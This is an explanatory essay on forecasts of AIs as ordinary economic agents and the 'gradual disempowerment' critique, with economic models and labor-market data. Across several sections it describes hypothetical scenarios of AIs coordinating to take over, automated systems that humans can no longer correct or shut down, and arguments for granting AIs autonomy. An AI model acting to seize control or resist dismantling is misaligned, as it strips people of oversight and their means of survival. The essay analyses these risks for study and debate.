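# AIs as normal economic agents and the gradual disempowerment critique

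## What is the picture of AIs as normal economic agents?

Some forecasters expect advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems to join the existing economy, where they would do jobs, buy and sell, perhaps own things, and mostly obey the law, much as people and companies do. Much of this picture comes from Ege Erdil, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, three researchers who worked at the research group Epoch AI and then founded a startup, Mechanize. Its launch notice, which *You Better Mechanize* reproduces, gives the aim as "the full automation of the economy", so the founders have a commercial stake in the future they predict. They see little danger of a violent end to human rule. Their critics warn of gradual disempowerment, in which people could lose their influence over the economy, the state and culture as AIs replace them in many small steps, without a coordinated seizure of power.

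Economists divide the inputs to production into labor, the work people do, and capital, the stock of productive assets such as land, factories and data centers, including the company shares that represent ownership of them. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labor, and most of the rest goes to the owners of capital. Full automation means that machines can do all, or nearly all, economically valuable work more cheaply than people. Broad automation is one path to full automation, in which AI spreads through ordinary jobs across the economy instead of mainly speeding up research and development (R&D).

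Alignment is the degree to which an AI does what a particular party wants, such as its developer, owner or user. It matters which party is meant, because an AI that faithfully serves a bank can still serve the bank's borrowers badly. The Mechanize founders believe that alignment to developers and users is going well, and they defend this view in Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. An AI takeover is a seizure of control by AIs through force, deception or other unlawful means.

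### Ordinary work before research

Many people in the industry expect AI to change the world mainly through science. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, popularized the image of a "country of geniuses in a data center". Erdil and Barnett argued against this view in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, starting with growth accounting. Output per hour in the United States grew about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. Official estimates attribute about 0.2 percentage points of that to R&D by private firms. Publicly funded research adds perhaps as much again, bringing the total to about a fifth of the growth. About half of the growth came from capital deepening, meaning more and better equipment for each worker, and much of the rest came from better management, learning on the job and the spread of known techniques.

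They then compare what a firm or country would gain from adding more labor with what it would gain from adding more R&D. The elasticity of output with respect to labor is the percentage by which output rises when labor rises by 1%. For the US economy it is around 0.6, and Epoch AI puts the figure for R&D at roughly a fifth of that. Doubling the workforce alone would therefore multiply output by 2^0.6, or about 1.5, while doubling R&D alone would multiply it by 2^0.12, or about 1.09. Employers also spend about twenty times as much on labor overall as on research labor, so someone who wants to make money with AI workers would do better to use them across the economy than only in research.

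The long-run effect is larger still because AI would let investment expand the labor force. A richer economy can build more factories, but it can't produce more human workers the same way. If AIs can do the work, the economy can reinvest its output in more machines, more AI workers and further productivity gains. Erdil and Barnett think this feedback could eventually push growth to ten times today's rate or higher. Research contributes to the feedback but isn't its main driver.

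The obvious reply is that AI research is a special case, because AIs could improve AI. In what forecasters call a software-only singularity, automated researchers find better algorithms, the better algorithms let the same computers run more and smarter researchers, and the loop accelerates without anyone building a single new chip. Erdil and Barnett doubt that it would run for long, since researchers also need experiments, and experiments need computing power. How much this matters depends on how easily one input can stand in for the other, a quantity that economists call the elasticity of substitution and write as σ. With research effort E, computing power C and equal weights, a standard formula is

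research output = (½E^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Epoch AI borrows an estimate of σ = 0.7 for labor and capital in US manufacturing, which makes ρ about −0.43. If E and C both start at 1 and C stays there, even unlimited research effort raises output only about fivefold. On these numbers, the loop stops early and further progress has to wait for more chips. Making those chips requires more factories and electricity, and so involves a good part of the rest of the economy.

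But that number comes from factory data, and Erdil and Barnett concede that nobody has a good estimate for AI research. If σ is 1 or higher, there is no ceiling. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) called these arguments "not very strong" and gave about a 10% chance that within a decade algorithmic progress would speed up tenfold for at least a few months while the stock of computing power at most doubled.

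Erdil and Barnett also expect AI to automate much of the ordinary workforce before it fully takes over research, because research takes more than the abstract reasoning that AI does best. They took the fourteen tasks that a US occupational survey lists for medical scientists and judged that abstract reasoning alone would suffice for six of them, but for only one of the five most important. The others require handling samples, running equipment, coordinating with colleagues or keeping a long project on course. An AI that could do all of that could already do many less demanding jobs.

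This picture makes a sudden AI takeover less likely. In the classic story of such a takeover, one system inside one company improves itself so quickly that it outstrips every rival and every defense before the outside world reacts. If progress depends on chips, data and supply chains, such a system cannot pull far ahead alone. Instead, the approach to powerful AI would be what Epoch AI calls "diffuse and salient". Many firms would deploy many AIs, large numbers of people would lose their jobs, and public opinion would shift long before the most dramatic effects arrived. A sudden takeover is still possible, because an elasticity measures what an input adds to output, and military or strategic advantage need not follow output. For example, automated research in cyberweapons or chip design could greatly affect the balance of power while adding little to national income.

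### How soon

The three founders share this picture but disagree about when it will arrive. In *Is it 3 Years, or 3 Decades Away?*, a March 2025 podcast episode, Erdil and Barnett compared their median estimates of the time until the economy grows by more than 5% a year for a couple of years. Erdil's was about 35 years and Barnett's was 10 to 15. Barnett's median for growth of 30% a year was 20 years or slightly more, partly because he was only 70 to 80% sure that even AI as good as humans at everything would produce it.

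Erdil had already shortened his estimate of how long it would take to automate nearly all fully remote jobs. In *AI Timelines* (2023), a dialogue with the researchers Ajeya Cotra and Daniel Kokotajlo, his median was 40 years, compared with Cotra's 13 and Kokotajlo's 4. In the March 2025 podcast he said 30, mainly because AI companies' revenues had grown faster than he expected. Barnett asked why, if every revision went the same way, he did not "update all the way". Erdil answered that he had not revised his estimate often enough to show a bias.

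By late April 2025, Erdil's median estimate was 20 years, with a 30% chance of full automation of remote work within 10. He based it on how much money AI would have to earn. Jobs that people can do from home account for about $7.4 trillion a year in US wages, and perhaps $20 trillion worldwide. If the chipmaker NVIDIA's revenue kept growing at its existing pace, it would reach that sum in seven or eight years, and Erdil then allowed for a slowdown like the one internet companies went through after 2000. His median date had moved from about 2063 to about 2045 in roughly seventeen months. Besiroglu's was around five years earlier than Erdil's. The April 2025 estimate appears to be Erdil's latest, and Barnett seems not to have published a revision of his.

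FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* found that every forecaster in its sample who changed a date between January and April 2026 chose an earlier one. The Remote Labor Index, a test built by the Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs, gives AI systems whole freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The best success rate rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). A sixfold rise in nine months fits poorly with a wait of two decades. It conflicts less with the claim that automation will arrive job by job, and AI still lags on messy work. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* describes a real café and shop where AI managers struggle with staff, suppliers and government paperwork, and treats the gap between clean and messy tasks as one of the large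 open questions in forecasting. The economic-agent picture could hold even if timelines are much shorter than Erdil's, but a fast transition would leave less room for the long, visible adjustment that he and Barnett describe.

### One economy, shared with humans

In April 2025 Erdil and Besiroglu gave an interview to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who disclosed that he had invested in their company. Patel raised a worry of Kokotajlo's by asking when "the robot economy, or the AI economy" would hold more physical power than the human one. Erdil rejected the premise that AIs would have a separate economy. Besiroglu argued on cost grounds that AIs would do far better to use existing markets, suppliers and transport networks than to set up "on some island somewhere".

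Erdil therefore forecast that AIs would grow from a small part of the workforce to doing the vast majority of the work while staying within a framework of norms and rules that helps everyone, including AIs, coordinate. AIs would lose a lot by breaking this framework, and once they received almost all of the economy's income, they would gain little by taking the rest from humans.

Patel objected with two historical examples. The East India Company traded through Indian markets and relied on Indian labor, and the conquistadors depended on local workers to mine their silver. Both were integrated into local economies and still took over. This objection seems important to me because it separates two claims that the interview tends to conflate.

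Besiroglu is very probably right that existing markets are useful to AIs, but that doesn't settle whether AIs would keep respecting the people in those markets once they no longer needed them. Erdil accepted that AIs driving most of the economy could probably take over if they somehow coordinated to do so. He doubted that they would, partly because "all AIs" may be no more natural a faction than "all young people", and partly because the preferences of current systems gave him no reason to expect it.

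### Tools, agents and owners

The phrase "economic agent" covers three rather different arrangements, and authors slide between them.

In the most modest version of the picture, AIs are owned tools. This is their legal status today. Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing* points out that AI companies own their systems, sell the systems' labor and keep the proceeds. Erdil and Barnett's argument about broad automation requires only this version, because the elasticities are the same if AIs are just software that firms deploy in place of staff.

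AIs may also act as agents for owners, setting prices, choosing suppliers and running operations while a person or company keeps the profit. For example, Gil (2026) reported in *This Startup Wants to Buy a Company* that Skyfall AI planned to spend up to $1 million on a small software or online retail business and let its AI handle pricing, marketing, customer support, finance and operations, with less human involvement over time. Erdil and Besiroglu's description of AIs as a growing part of the workforce fits this arrangement best.

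AIs could also be owners themselves, with legal rights. In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett (2024) proposed legal freedoms that would let AIs pursue their goals openly and within the law. The legal scholars Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that AIs should be able to make contracts and hold property, as corporations do, to lower the risk of conflict with humans. Erdil's remark about AIs receiving almost all of the income fits this arrangement, whether or not he meant it to, since a tool receives no income and neither does an agent whose owner keeps the profit. So his reason for expecting AIs to leave human wealth alone applies directly only where AIs keep what they earn. Under the other two arrangements, the income goes to the humans who own the machines, and the question is what they do with it.

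None of the three requires an AI to break a law, and the critics worry about what could happen even if no AI does. Patel raised a similar concern in the interview when he said that a takeover could result from a peaceful negotiation in which outmatched humans accept "these meager concessions", though he was using "takeover" more broadly than the unlawful seizure defined above. Besiroglu replied that a peaceful process is much less worrying and might leave humans far richer. *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* (Barnett, 2025) questions whether preventing human disempowerment should be the primary goal at all. But both founders in the interview expected AIs to end up doing most of the work, and Besiroglu allowed that AIs might come to decide much of what happens in the world. This leaves open what would happen to human control if every step towards that outcome were a lawful sale,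 hire or investment.

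## How could humans lose control if no AI breaks the law?

The influential paper *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, January 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people largely because they cannot run without them. If AIs do the work instead, that reason disappears, and people could lose their influence through a long series of ordinary business and government decisions. The paper's six authors include the computer scientists David Krueger and David Duvenaud. A conference version, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, appeared that July at ICML, a leading machine learning conference.

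### Two kinds of control

"Gradual Disempowerment" applies the word "alignment" to institutions as well as AIs. An institution is aligned with people to the degree that it gives them what they want, individually or collectively. People have explicit control when they steer an institution on purpose, for example by voting, striking, boycotting a company or choosing where to work. They also have implicit control, which nobody needs to exercise deliberately, because an institution that relies on human labor and thought has to keep enough people fed, trained and willing to cooperate.

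The paper illustrates implicit control with a cup of coffee. A customer in a rich country can buy one because farmers, agricultural scientists, truck drivers and baristas all work for their own reasons, and because somebody pays the customer for useful work too. Nobody in the chain has to care about the customer. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US output, and most of the country's income goes to labor, so most economic activity depends on humans as both workers and consumers. If AIs did the work, the customer would no longer earn wages, and nothing else in the chain guarantees that the customer could still get coffee.

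### The argument in steps

The paper lists six core claims. The version below adds two predictions that the paper defends separately, one about what AIs will be able to do and one about competition, and labels each statement by type.

1. Economies, states and cultures now give people roughly what they want. (Empirical)
2. They do so partly because people steer them deliberately and partly because they depend on human work and thought. (Empirical)
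3. AIs will become able to do nearly all of this work better or more cheaply than people. (Prediction)
4. Firms and governments that keep people in the work will lose out to those that don't. (Prediction)
5. As institutions come to depend less on people, deliberate control will weaken too, and the institutions will drift away from what people want. (Prediction)
6. Where an institution already rewards something harmful to people, AIs will pursue the reward more effectively. (Prediction)
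7. Drift in one institution will make drift in the others worse. (Prediction, with some historical evidence)
8. People are disempowered when they can't meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes, and a permanent loss of this kind is an existential catastrophe. (Definition)

Conclusion: steady AI progress carries a substantial risk of permanently disempowering humanity, even if no AI sets out to seize power.

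Under this definition, a rich and comfortable humanity with no say over its future would still have suffered an existential catastrophe. Someone could accept every prediction on the list and still disagree that the outcome should be called one.

Whether institutions serve people today is disputed. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* acknowledges wars and pollution but points out that humanity has grown more numerous, richer and longer-lived. The Effective Altruism Forum post *preconditions of gradual disempowerment* questions whether civilization is still organized around human flourishing, and suggests that the decline may have begun long before AI. If it did, institutions drifted from serving people even while they needed them, which makes it harder for the critics to explain what AI would change. But it would also give little reason to expect institutions to serve people once they no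 longer need them.

The claim about dependence is hard to test because every society so far has run on human labor. Kulveit and colleagues accept that such societies have seized property, revoked rights and committed genocide. They claim only that dependence limited how badly societies could treat people, since people kept some influence and systems that failed to meet basic needs eventually collapsed. The best available evidence comes from states that depend less on their citizens, such as those that rely on oil income.

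"Gradual Disempowerment" gives several reasons to expect competition to make firms replace people with AI, even where many would rather they didn't. AIs may come to make faster and better decisions about investment and supplies, so a company that insists on human approval would fall behind. A company can copy a trained AI for the cost of the computing power, while a human expert takes years to train. Employers must follow minimum-wage and safety rules for human workers, but few similar rules apply to AI. Expecting automation can also speed it up. A student who expects AI to do most translation has less reason to spend years learning a language, which leaves fewer human translators to hire later.

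Those who adopt AI first may not notice any loss. In the sequence 80,000 Hours describes, early adopters do well, so their competitors copy them. Later, a company's board tries to overrule its AI's strategy and the share price falls, while officials find that they don't understand the systems behind public services well enough to change them.

This argument is most convincing for firms in open markets. A court or a tax office has no competitor that can take its customers, so for governments *Gradual Disempowerment* relies on rivalry between countries, the savings from automation and the appeal of officials who never disobey.

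In the economy, people's deliberate control could weaken if they have no work to withhold and little money to spend. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers, and a boycott works because the company wants the boycotters' money. A vote's legal force doesn't depend on the voter's job, but *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that politicians may rely on AIs for advice and for drafting laws, and that a state which needs its citizens less has less to lose by ignoring them. The connection between work and political influence is less direct than the one between work and strikes, and it needs its own evidence.

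### One lawful chain of events

In an invented example, an insurance company employs 1,000 claims handlers at a cost of $80 million a year. An AI service can do the same work for $20 million, so the company lays off the handlers and saves $60 million a year. It spends $3 million of the savings on lobbying against a rule requiring human review of every rejected claim, and another $3 million on advertisements that present instant decisions as modern and fair. The legislature repeals the rule, and customers get used to dealing with software.

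The company then decides to replace the 200 managers who used to review the rejections. This time it meets less resistance. The handlers' union has no members left there to strike, the legal obstacle is gone, the public finds automated decisions normal, and the company has more money for persuasion than before. Its competitors must make the same cuts or charge higher prices. Every step is legal, and none requires an AI to have its own plans.

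Each link in this chain has precedents. Companies already lobby, donate to campaigns, advertise and buy media outlets. Kulveit and colleagues cite the tobacco industry, which used its money for decades to influence public policy and attitudes to smoking. They add that most of the largest social media sites belong to companies that have invested heavily in advanced AI.

Institutions can correct one another, as when governments regulate markets or public opinion restrains governments. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that these connections can spread harm just as easily, and that using one institution to repair another may only move the problem. Suppose a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income. People can then buy things again, but they now depend on the government for their living, while the government no longer depends on their taxes. If the government also regulates AI-made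 culture to protect people from manipulation, it gains power over what they see and hear. Giving voters more direct power over the government would help with that, but it would also leave the government more exposed to AI-made culture's influence on voters.

How far the insurance company's chain would run depends on how strongly each round of replacement encourages the next. Suppose that every 100 replacements weaken resistance enough to allow another 100 × k that would not otherwise have happened. If k is between 0 and 1, the total is

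100 × (1 + k + k² + …) = 100 / (1 − k).

With k = 0.5, the process stops at 200 jobs, and with k = 0.9, it stops at 1,000. If k is 1 or more, it continues until no jobs are left to replace. Kulveit and colleagues give good reasons to think k is above zero in many cases, but they don't estimate it. A public backlash would reduce k.

The philosopher Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, raises the related objection that the paper considers only feedback that makes matters worse, and so depicts a society that slides toward catastrophe without serious opposition. He expects social conflict, partly because people act on what they believe is coming. Customers who think a bank will fail can cause it to fail by withdrawing their money, and fear of advanced AI could similarly set off major upheavals before the technology arrives.

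This is partly unfair, since Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice what was happening and coordinate to stop it. They answer "not necessarily", because companies would use their growing wealth to win over politicians and the public. But this shows only that resistance could fail, and the likelihood of gradual disempowerment depends largely on how strong that resistance would be.

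### From less influence to none

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between relative and absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people may live better than today on income from shares, welfare payments or a universal basic income. But AIs make more and more economic decisions, and a growing part of what the economy produces serves no human purpose. In the absolute case, people struggle to meet their basic needs even though the economy is very rich.

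People could become poorer even as their incomes rise, because AI-run businesses could outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. A family whose income doubles can buy less food than before if the price of food triples. As human customers account for a smaller share of total spending, companies might also stop making costly goods that only humans need, or stop maintaining the supply chains behind them. Entertainment and other products of cheap machine thinking could still be abundant.

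*Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people might be unable to reverse this process, because it weakens the means they would use to do so, which are strikes, elections and ultimately revolt. It also warns that people may not recognize some of the harm until it is too late. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano said that once people have built a collective system much more powerful than themselves, they have no alternative to it, and it could stop them from dismantling it. He added that almost everyone doing anything in the world, AIs included, would oppose the attempt.

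Extinction would require a further step after humans lose control. Kulveit and colleagues reason that human flourishing takes substantial resources on a global scale, which people without influence may not be able to keep. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, thinks it unlikely that humans would survive the process for long. Kulveit and colleagues also quote the researcher Andrew Critch, whose personal estimate in 2024 was a 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AIs in a way that led to its extinction. They give no probability or timetable of their own.

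Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, insist that permanent disempowerment and extinction each need their own argument. People who hand decisions to AIs may keep the right to take them back, other ways to get the work done, and institutions that can change the arrangement. Showing that disempowerment would be permanent requires explaining how all of these would fail. Showing extinction also requires explaining why people scattered across the world in very different circumstances could not adapt. By this standard, the 2025 paper makes a much stronger case for relative disempowerment than for extinction. Its account of rising prices describes how people could lose access to necessities, but gives little reason to think that every group of people would lose it.

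### Where the idea came from

Christiano had described a similar decline, which he called "going out with a whimper", in *What failure looks like* (2019). Machine learning works by trial and error, so it is best at goals that are easy to measure. It could more easily lower the number of reported crimes than prevent crime, and more easily raise a company's profits than improve its customers' lives. At first people would notice the difference and correct the targets. Eventually the systems would become too complicated for them to do so, and human intentions would have less and less influence on society's direction. Countries that tried to slow down would fall behind economically and militarily.

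But the story described what would happen if researchers failed to solve intent alignment, the problem of getting AIs to try to do what people want. Christiano wrote in the comments that his median expectation was that people would solve it well enough to avoid catastrophe. He also thought the gradual phase might last only about a year before AIs seized control outright.

Critch (2021) puts more weight on competition. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, he imagines companies that automate their management and trade increasingly with one another, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from human-run firms. For a while, humans get cheap goods and generous retirement packages. By the time they realize that the companies no longer serve them, they are too dependent on the companies to shut them down. The production web then uses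 up or destroys the farmland, water and air that people need.

Critch tells the story three ways, all with the same ending. Software replaces managers first in one version and engineers first in another, and in the third, banks automate to keep up. Critch uses the term "robust agent-agnostic process" for a process that keeps going no matter who carries out each step. For example, a group walking to a restaurant still gets there if one person wanders off or someone else takes the lead. Critch concludes that fixing or shutting down a single AI or company may not be enough if competition would lead another to take its place.

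Kulveit and colleagues added an account of why institutions serve people. Without it, the earlier stories don't explain why competition, which has existed for centuries, would suddenly start to harm humans. They also extended the argument from companies to states and culture, and explained why repairing one of these might weaken another. They claimed that humans could lose control in this way even if each AI did what its owner asked, which Christiano's story had not assumed.

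### The case in 2026

In October 2026, Kulveit and colleagues still listed the same six claims on their website, where they wrote that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process. By then, the idea had reached a general audience through CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop* (2026). 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers, considers the problem potentially very important but is still very uncertain how likely it is.

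*Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that humans will probably have to compete with teams of humans and AIs before they compete with AIs working alone. If these teams are more efficient but their work reflects human values less well, important work could drift away from those values while people are still doing part of it. In *Will AI Harm Us?*, Skorburg (2026) expects people to reorganize their work to suit AIs, much as Waymo started its driverless taxi service in suburban Phoenix, where the wide, sunny streets suited its cars. Skorburg worries more about this than about an AI rebellion.

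If the argument is right, the timing of any response matters. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues for taxing AI use before governments come to depend on revenue from AI and lose their incentive to look after citizens.

Evidence from workplaces is still limited. EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026) describes an MIT working group's study of AI projects at more than 20 companies. The article reports that workers there spent more time supervising automated systems and less time running processes by hand, but that the group found no consistent change in the skills the jobs required. These companies still depended on people, though for different tasks. However, the article also describes a warning from the researchers Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi that people who must repeatedly approve an AI's actions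 may stop paying attention, and that long reliance on automation may erode the skills they need to supervise it.

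## Would human labor stop mattering, and what would happen to wages?

The critics' argument depends on institutions ceasing to need human work. Economists measure that need by the wage, which is what an hour of work earns, and by the labor share, which is the part of national income that goes to people for their work. The wage can rise while the labor share falls. If a country's income grows a hundredfold while its total wages double, workers are twice as rich, but a labor share of 60% has fallen to 1.2%.

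### A model in which workers would not be missed

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo, who sits on an advisory council at Anthropic, works out how this could happen. He assumes that AI becomes able to do all economically valuable work, given enough computing power, and that the supply of computing power grows without limit. The supply is still finite at any given moment, so using it for one job means not using it for another.

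Restrepo divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work is work the economy needs more of to keep growing. Likely examples are producing food and energy, maintaining infrastructure, doing science and delivering goods. Supplementary work is valuable, but the economy can grow indefinitely without more of it. Restrepo suggests it might include hospitality, crafts, literature and even the work of judges.

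In the model, machines eventually do every bottleneck task, though people may do some of the work alongside them. If only people did a bottleneck task, the number of people would limit its output while everything else expanded, and its price would rise until using machines became profitable. Some supplementary work may stay entirely human because its price never rises that far.

This changes how people and machines combine. Before full automation they multiply each other's output, and without workers there is no output at all. Afterwards, their contributions simply add up. Suppose that reproducing an hour of an accountant's work takes 100 units of computing power. An accountant who works for an hour frees those 100 units for use elsewhere, which is worth exactly as much to the economy as 100 extra units. If every kind of work is a bottleneck, total output is therefore

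output = A × (Q + H),

where Q is the supply of computing power, H is all human work converted into the computing power needed to reproduce it, and A is what one unit of computing power produces. When output grows, it grows because Q does.

If an hour of the accountant's work would take a machine 100 units of computing power, and each unit produces 50 cents' worth of output, the accountant earns $50 an hour. Nobody would pay more, since a machine could do the job for that price. People with several skills earn the most by doing whatever takes machines the most computing power. Supplementary jobs that stay human pay less than it would cost to automate them, which is why nobody has automated them.

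The labor share in this case is H / (Q + H). With H at 100 units, it falls from 50% to 1% as Q grows from 100 units to 9,900, and the accountant still earns $50. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second and that the economy's computers might one day perform 10^54. At the upper brain estimate, eight billion people would then supply about one part in 10^26 of the total. By the same estimates, today's computers perform 10^21 operations per second, so their capacity would have to grow about 80,000-fold to match humanity's even at the lower brain estimate. But an AI may need far less computing power than a brain to do the same job, so this comparison is a poor guide to timing.

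The model's result for the level of wages is more favorable, as Restrepo shows that total wages would be at least as high as before AI. Suppose a small group of workers moves to a zone without AI and produces exactly as it did before. If the group could earn more there than in the AI economy, the move would raise total output, and in a competitive market it would already have happened. So the group must earn at least as much in the AI economy as it could in the zone.

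That result covers workers as a whole, and some could still lose badly. It also assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. A zone without AI would need land and energy too, and AI companies might outbid it for both. Restrepo answers that AI would help expand the supply of such resources, and that wages and rents combined would still rise. But the rents go to whoever owns the land, so a tenant who lives on wages could end up poorer. Kulveit and colleagues described this danger when they warned that machines might outbid people for resources.

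How wages reach their final level depends on what holds automation back. If computing power is the constraint, automation spreads gradually and total wages rise throughout. If computing power is plentiful and better algorithms are the constraint, jobs disappear suddenly. Workers who do the last essential tasks that machines can't do may earn a large premium, which they lose when an algorithm takes over their last remaining task. High wages in an occupation are therefore weak evidence that its workers are safe from automation.

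Restrepo's title refers to what would happen if people stopped working. With today's elasticity of output with respect to labor, about 0.6, losing half the workforce would cut output by about a third, and losing all of it would cut output to zero. In an economy that follows Restrepo's formula and has a labor share of 1%, a strike by every worker on Earth would reduce output by 1%, even though each striker might have earned more than any worker does today. So good wages would not preserve workers' leverage, their ability to make an institution respond by withholding something it needs.

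### Comparative advantage and its limits

A common reply to fears about automation is that people will always have something worth selling, even to a machine that is better at everything. This follows from comparative advantage, which the economist David Ricardo developed for trade between countries. Suppose an AI and a human teacher can produce the following in an hour.

| | Reports | Lessons |
|---|---|---|
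| AI | 100 | 20 |
| Human teacher | 1 | 1 |

The AI is better at both teaching and writing reports, but it could write five reports in the time it takes to give one lesson. The teacher could write only one. If the teacher trades one lesson for three of the AI's reports, the teacher gets three reports for an hour's work instead of one, and the AI gives up three reports for a lesson instead of five. *On comparative advantage and AGI* describes a tool that Séb Krier of Google DeepMind built to illustrate this logic, but raises the question of how people who own no capital would survive if AI outcompeted their labor.

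Kulveit objects that the example treats the AI's time as scarce. A company that wants more lessons can start another copy of the AI, so the real cost of a lesson is the cost of running the copy. If that is 40 cents an hour, each of the copy's 20 lessons costs 2 cents, and the teacher can't charge more than 2 cents for an hour's work. The theorem still holds, because the teacher earns more by teaching than by writing reports that sell for 0.4 cents. But the teacher earns only 16 cents for eight hours of teaching. In Kulveit's own illustration, wages fall to a ten-thousandth of the minimum wage.

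Restrepo would agree that the machine's cost sets the teacher's wage, but the disagreement is about what that wage can buy. Measured in reports, the teacher has become richer, since an hour's work now buys five of them. If AI made food and housing cheaper to the same degree, 16 cents a day might be a good living. If land and energy stay scarce and AI companies want them too, it could be less than the teacher needs to survive. So the principle guarantees that both sides can gain from trade, but not that anyone will earn enough to live on.

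Kulveit adds that dealing with a person has costs. People are slow by machine standards and might not understand the formats AIs use with one another. If finding, briefing and checking the teacher costs a customer 3 cents a lesson, the AI's 2-cent lesson is better value even if the teacher works for free. A comparative advantage therefore doesn't guarantee a job. Five-year-olds must have one in something, but no modern company employs them. Adults whom AI firms won't hire could still work for one another, as in Restrepo's zone without AI, if they had the land and materials.

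### Could the labor share stay high?

*Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) predicted that full automation would drive labor's share of income to zero and make inequality extreme. *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Albrecht, 2026) finds it plausible that capital's share will rise, but argues that labor's share reaches zero only if machines are perfect substitutes for people in every task or capital outgrows labor forever. Albrecht calls this outcome a "knife-edge" and reports that Krier reached essentially the same conclusion.

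The second condition is demanding because investors stop adding capital once the return is too low. They want perhaps 3 to 5% a year for waiting, plus compensation for the value their machines lose. Rapid progress makes last year's AI hardware obsolete, and Albrecht thinks such hardware could plausibly lose 30% of its value each year. The next machine would then have to return at least 33% a year, however many machines already existed. If returns fell below that, capital would stop accumulating, perhaps when it took 70 or 80% of income.

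The first condition follows from Restrepo's model, since people and machines become interchangeable at a fixed rate once machines can do all the bottleneck work. The second holds because the model assumes that computing power grows without limit. Albrecht is right to question that assumption, but shortages of land, energy or materials seem to me a stronger reason to doubt it than obsolescence. An obsolete chip still computes as fast as before, and the better chip that made it obsolete adds more computing power per dollar.

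The critics' argument doesn't require labor's share of income to reach zero. A fall from 60% to 20% would already be an enormous change. But if people and machines still complemented each other then, as in Albrecht's intermediate scenario, a general strike would reduce output by more than the strikers' wages, so workers would keep more leverage than their share of income suggests.

The labor share could also stay high because some buyers want a person to do the work. People pay to watch humans play chess, although computers play better. Marginal Revolution's *The wisdom of Garett Jones* (2026) describes a thought experiment in which capital's share goes to zero because machines become so abundant that, like air, they have no price. It presents this as a way to test the opposite claim, not as a forecast.

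Trammell set out a careful version of this case, and then argued against it, in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). Suppose a person's satisfaction is

10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L)),

where K is the quantity of machine-made goods and L the quantity of human-made ones. Machines can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction and people at most 1. Even so, if L stays at 1, human work receives about 9% of spending when K is 1, 52% when K is 5 and 99% when K is 10. Someone who already has plenty of everything that machines make will pay almost nothing for more of it, but will still pay for a concert.

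Trammell doubts that spending would shift mostly to human-made services, mainly because people keep inventing new things to buy. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts and would spend nearly all their money on songs. Instead, they bought cars and smartphones. Similarly, the original Coca-Cola's share of US soda sales fell from over half in 1940 to under a fifth now, because rivals developed so many alternatives. AI could invent new products faster than people do. Human-made services also take up time, and if machine-made entertainment became good enough, many people might not attend a human concert even for free.

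Restrepo is skeptical for another reason and asks whether parents would deny a sick child a far better AI doctor because it lacked "the human touch". This is convincing for medicine but less so for sport or friendship, where the person is much of what people want. In the United States, wages in arts, entertainment and recreation are less than 0.6% of GDP, so they would have to grow enormously to replace most other pay. Forethought adds that a few stars might collect most of the money. Demand for human performers could protect some people's incomes without giving them much leverage, because power stations and supply chains would keep running if musicians went on strike.

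### What the labor market shows so far

The most detailed evidence comes from the payroll company ADP. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) tracked 3.5 to 5 million US employees each month at a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, and ranked occupations by how many of their tasks language models could do. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, total employment at these firms grew about 6%, and even in the most exposed fifth of occupations it grew about 4%.

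Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew about 10% in the other three fifths. That left employment in the exposed jobs 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest, compared with 15% in data from July 2025. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Firms were hiring fewer young people, but those already in exposed jobs did not leave or lose them at higher rates than their peers. Base pay did not adjust in a similar way. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mostly used AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where they mostly used it to assist their own work.

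Brynjolfsson and colleagues call these findings descriptive, not causal. In one version of the comparison, employment of young workers fell 18 percentage points further in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves that gap to 9 points, and also adjusting for interest rates and remote work leaves 8, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Education may be an alternative explanation, or it may be how AI has its effect, since language models are good at what colleges teach. Some of the gap also opened before ChatGPT's release, and it is smaller in national surveys.

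France shows a similar pattern. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues for the country's central bank, found that since late 2022 permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations where AI could most easily do or assist with the work. Contract terminations also fell, and total employment at firms that used AI intensively was similar to that at other firms. The study covered more than 1,500 occupations, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026), and Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the decline at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29.

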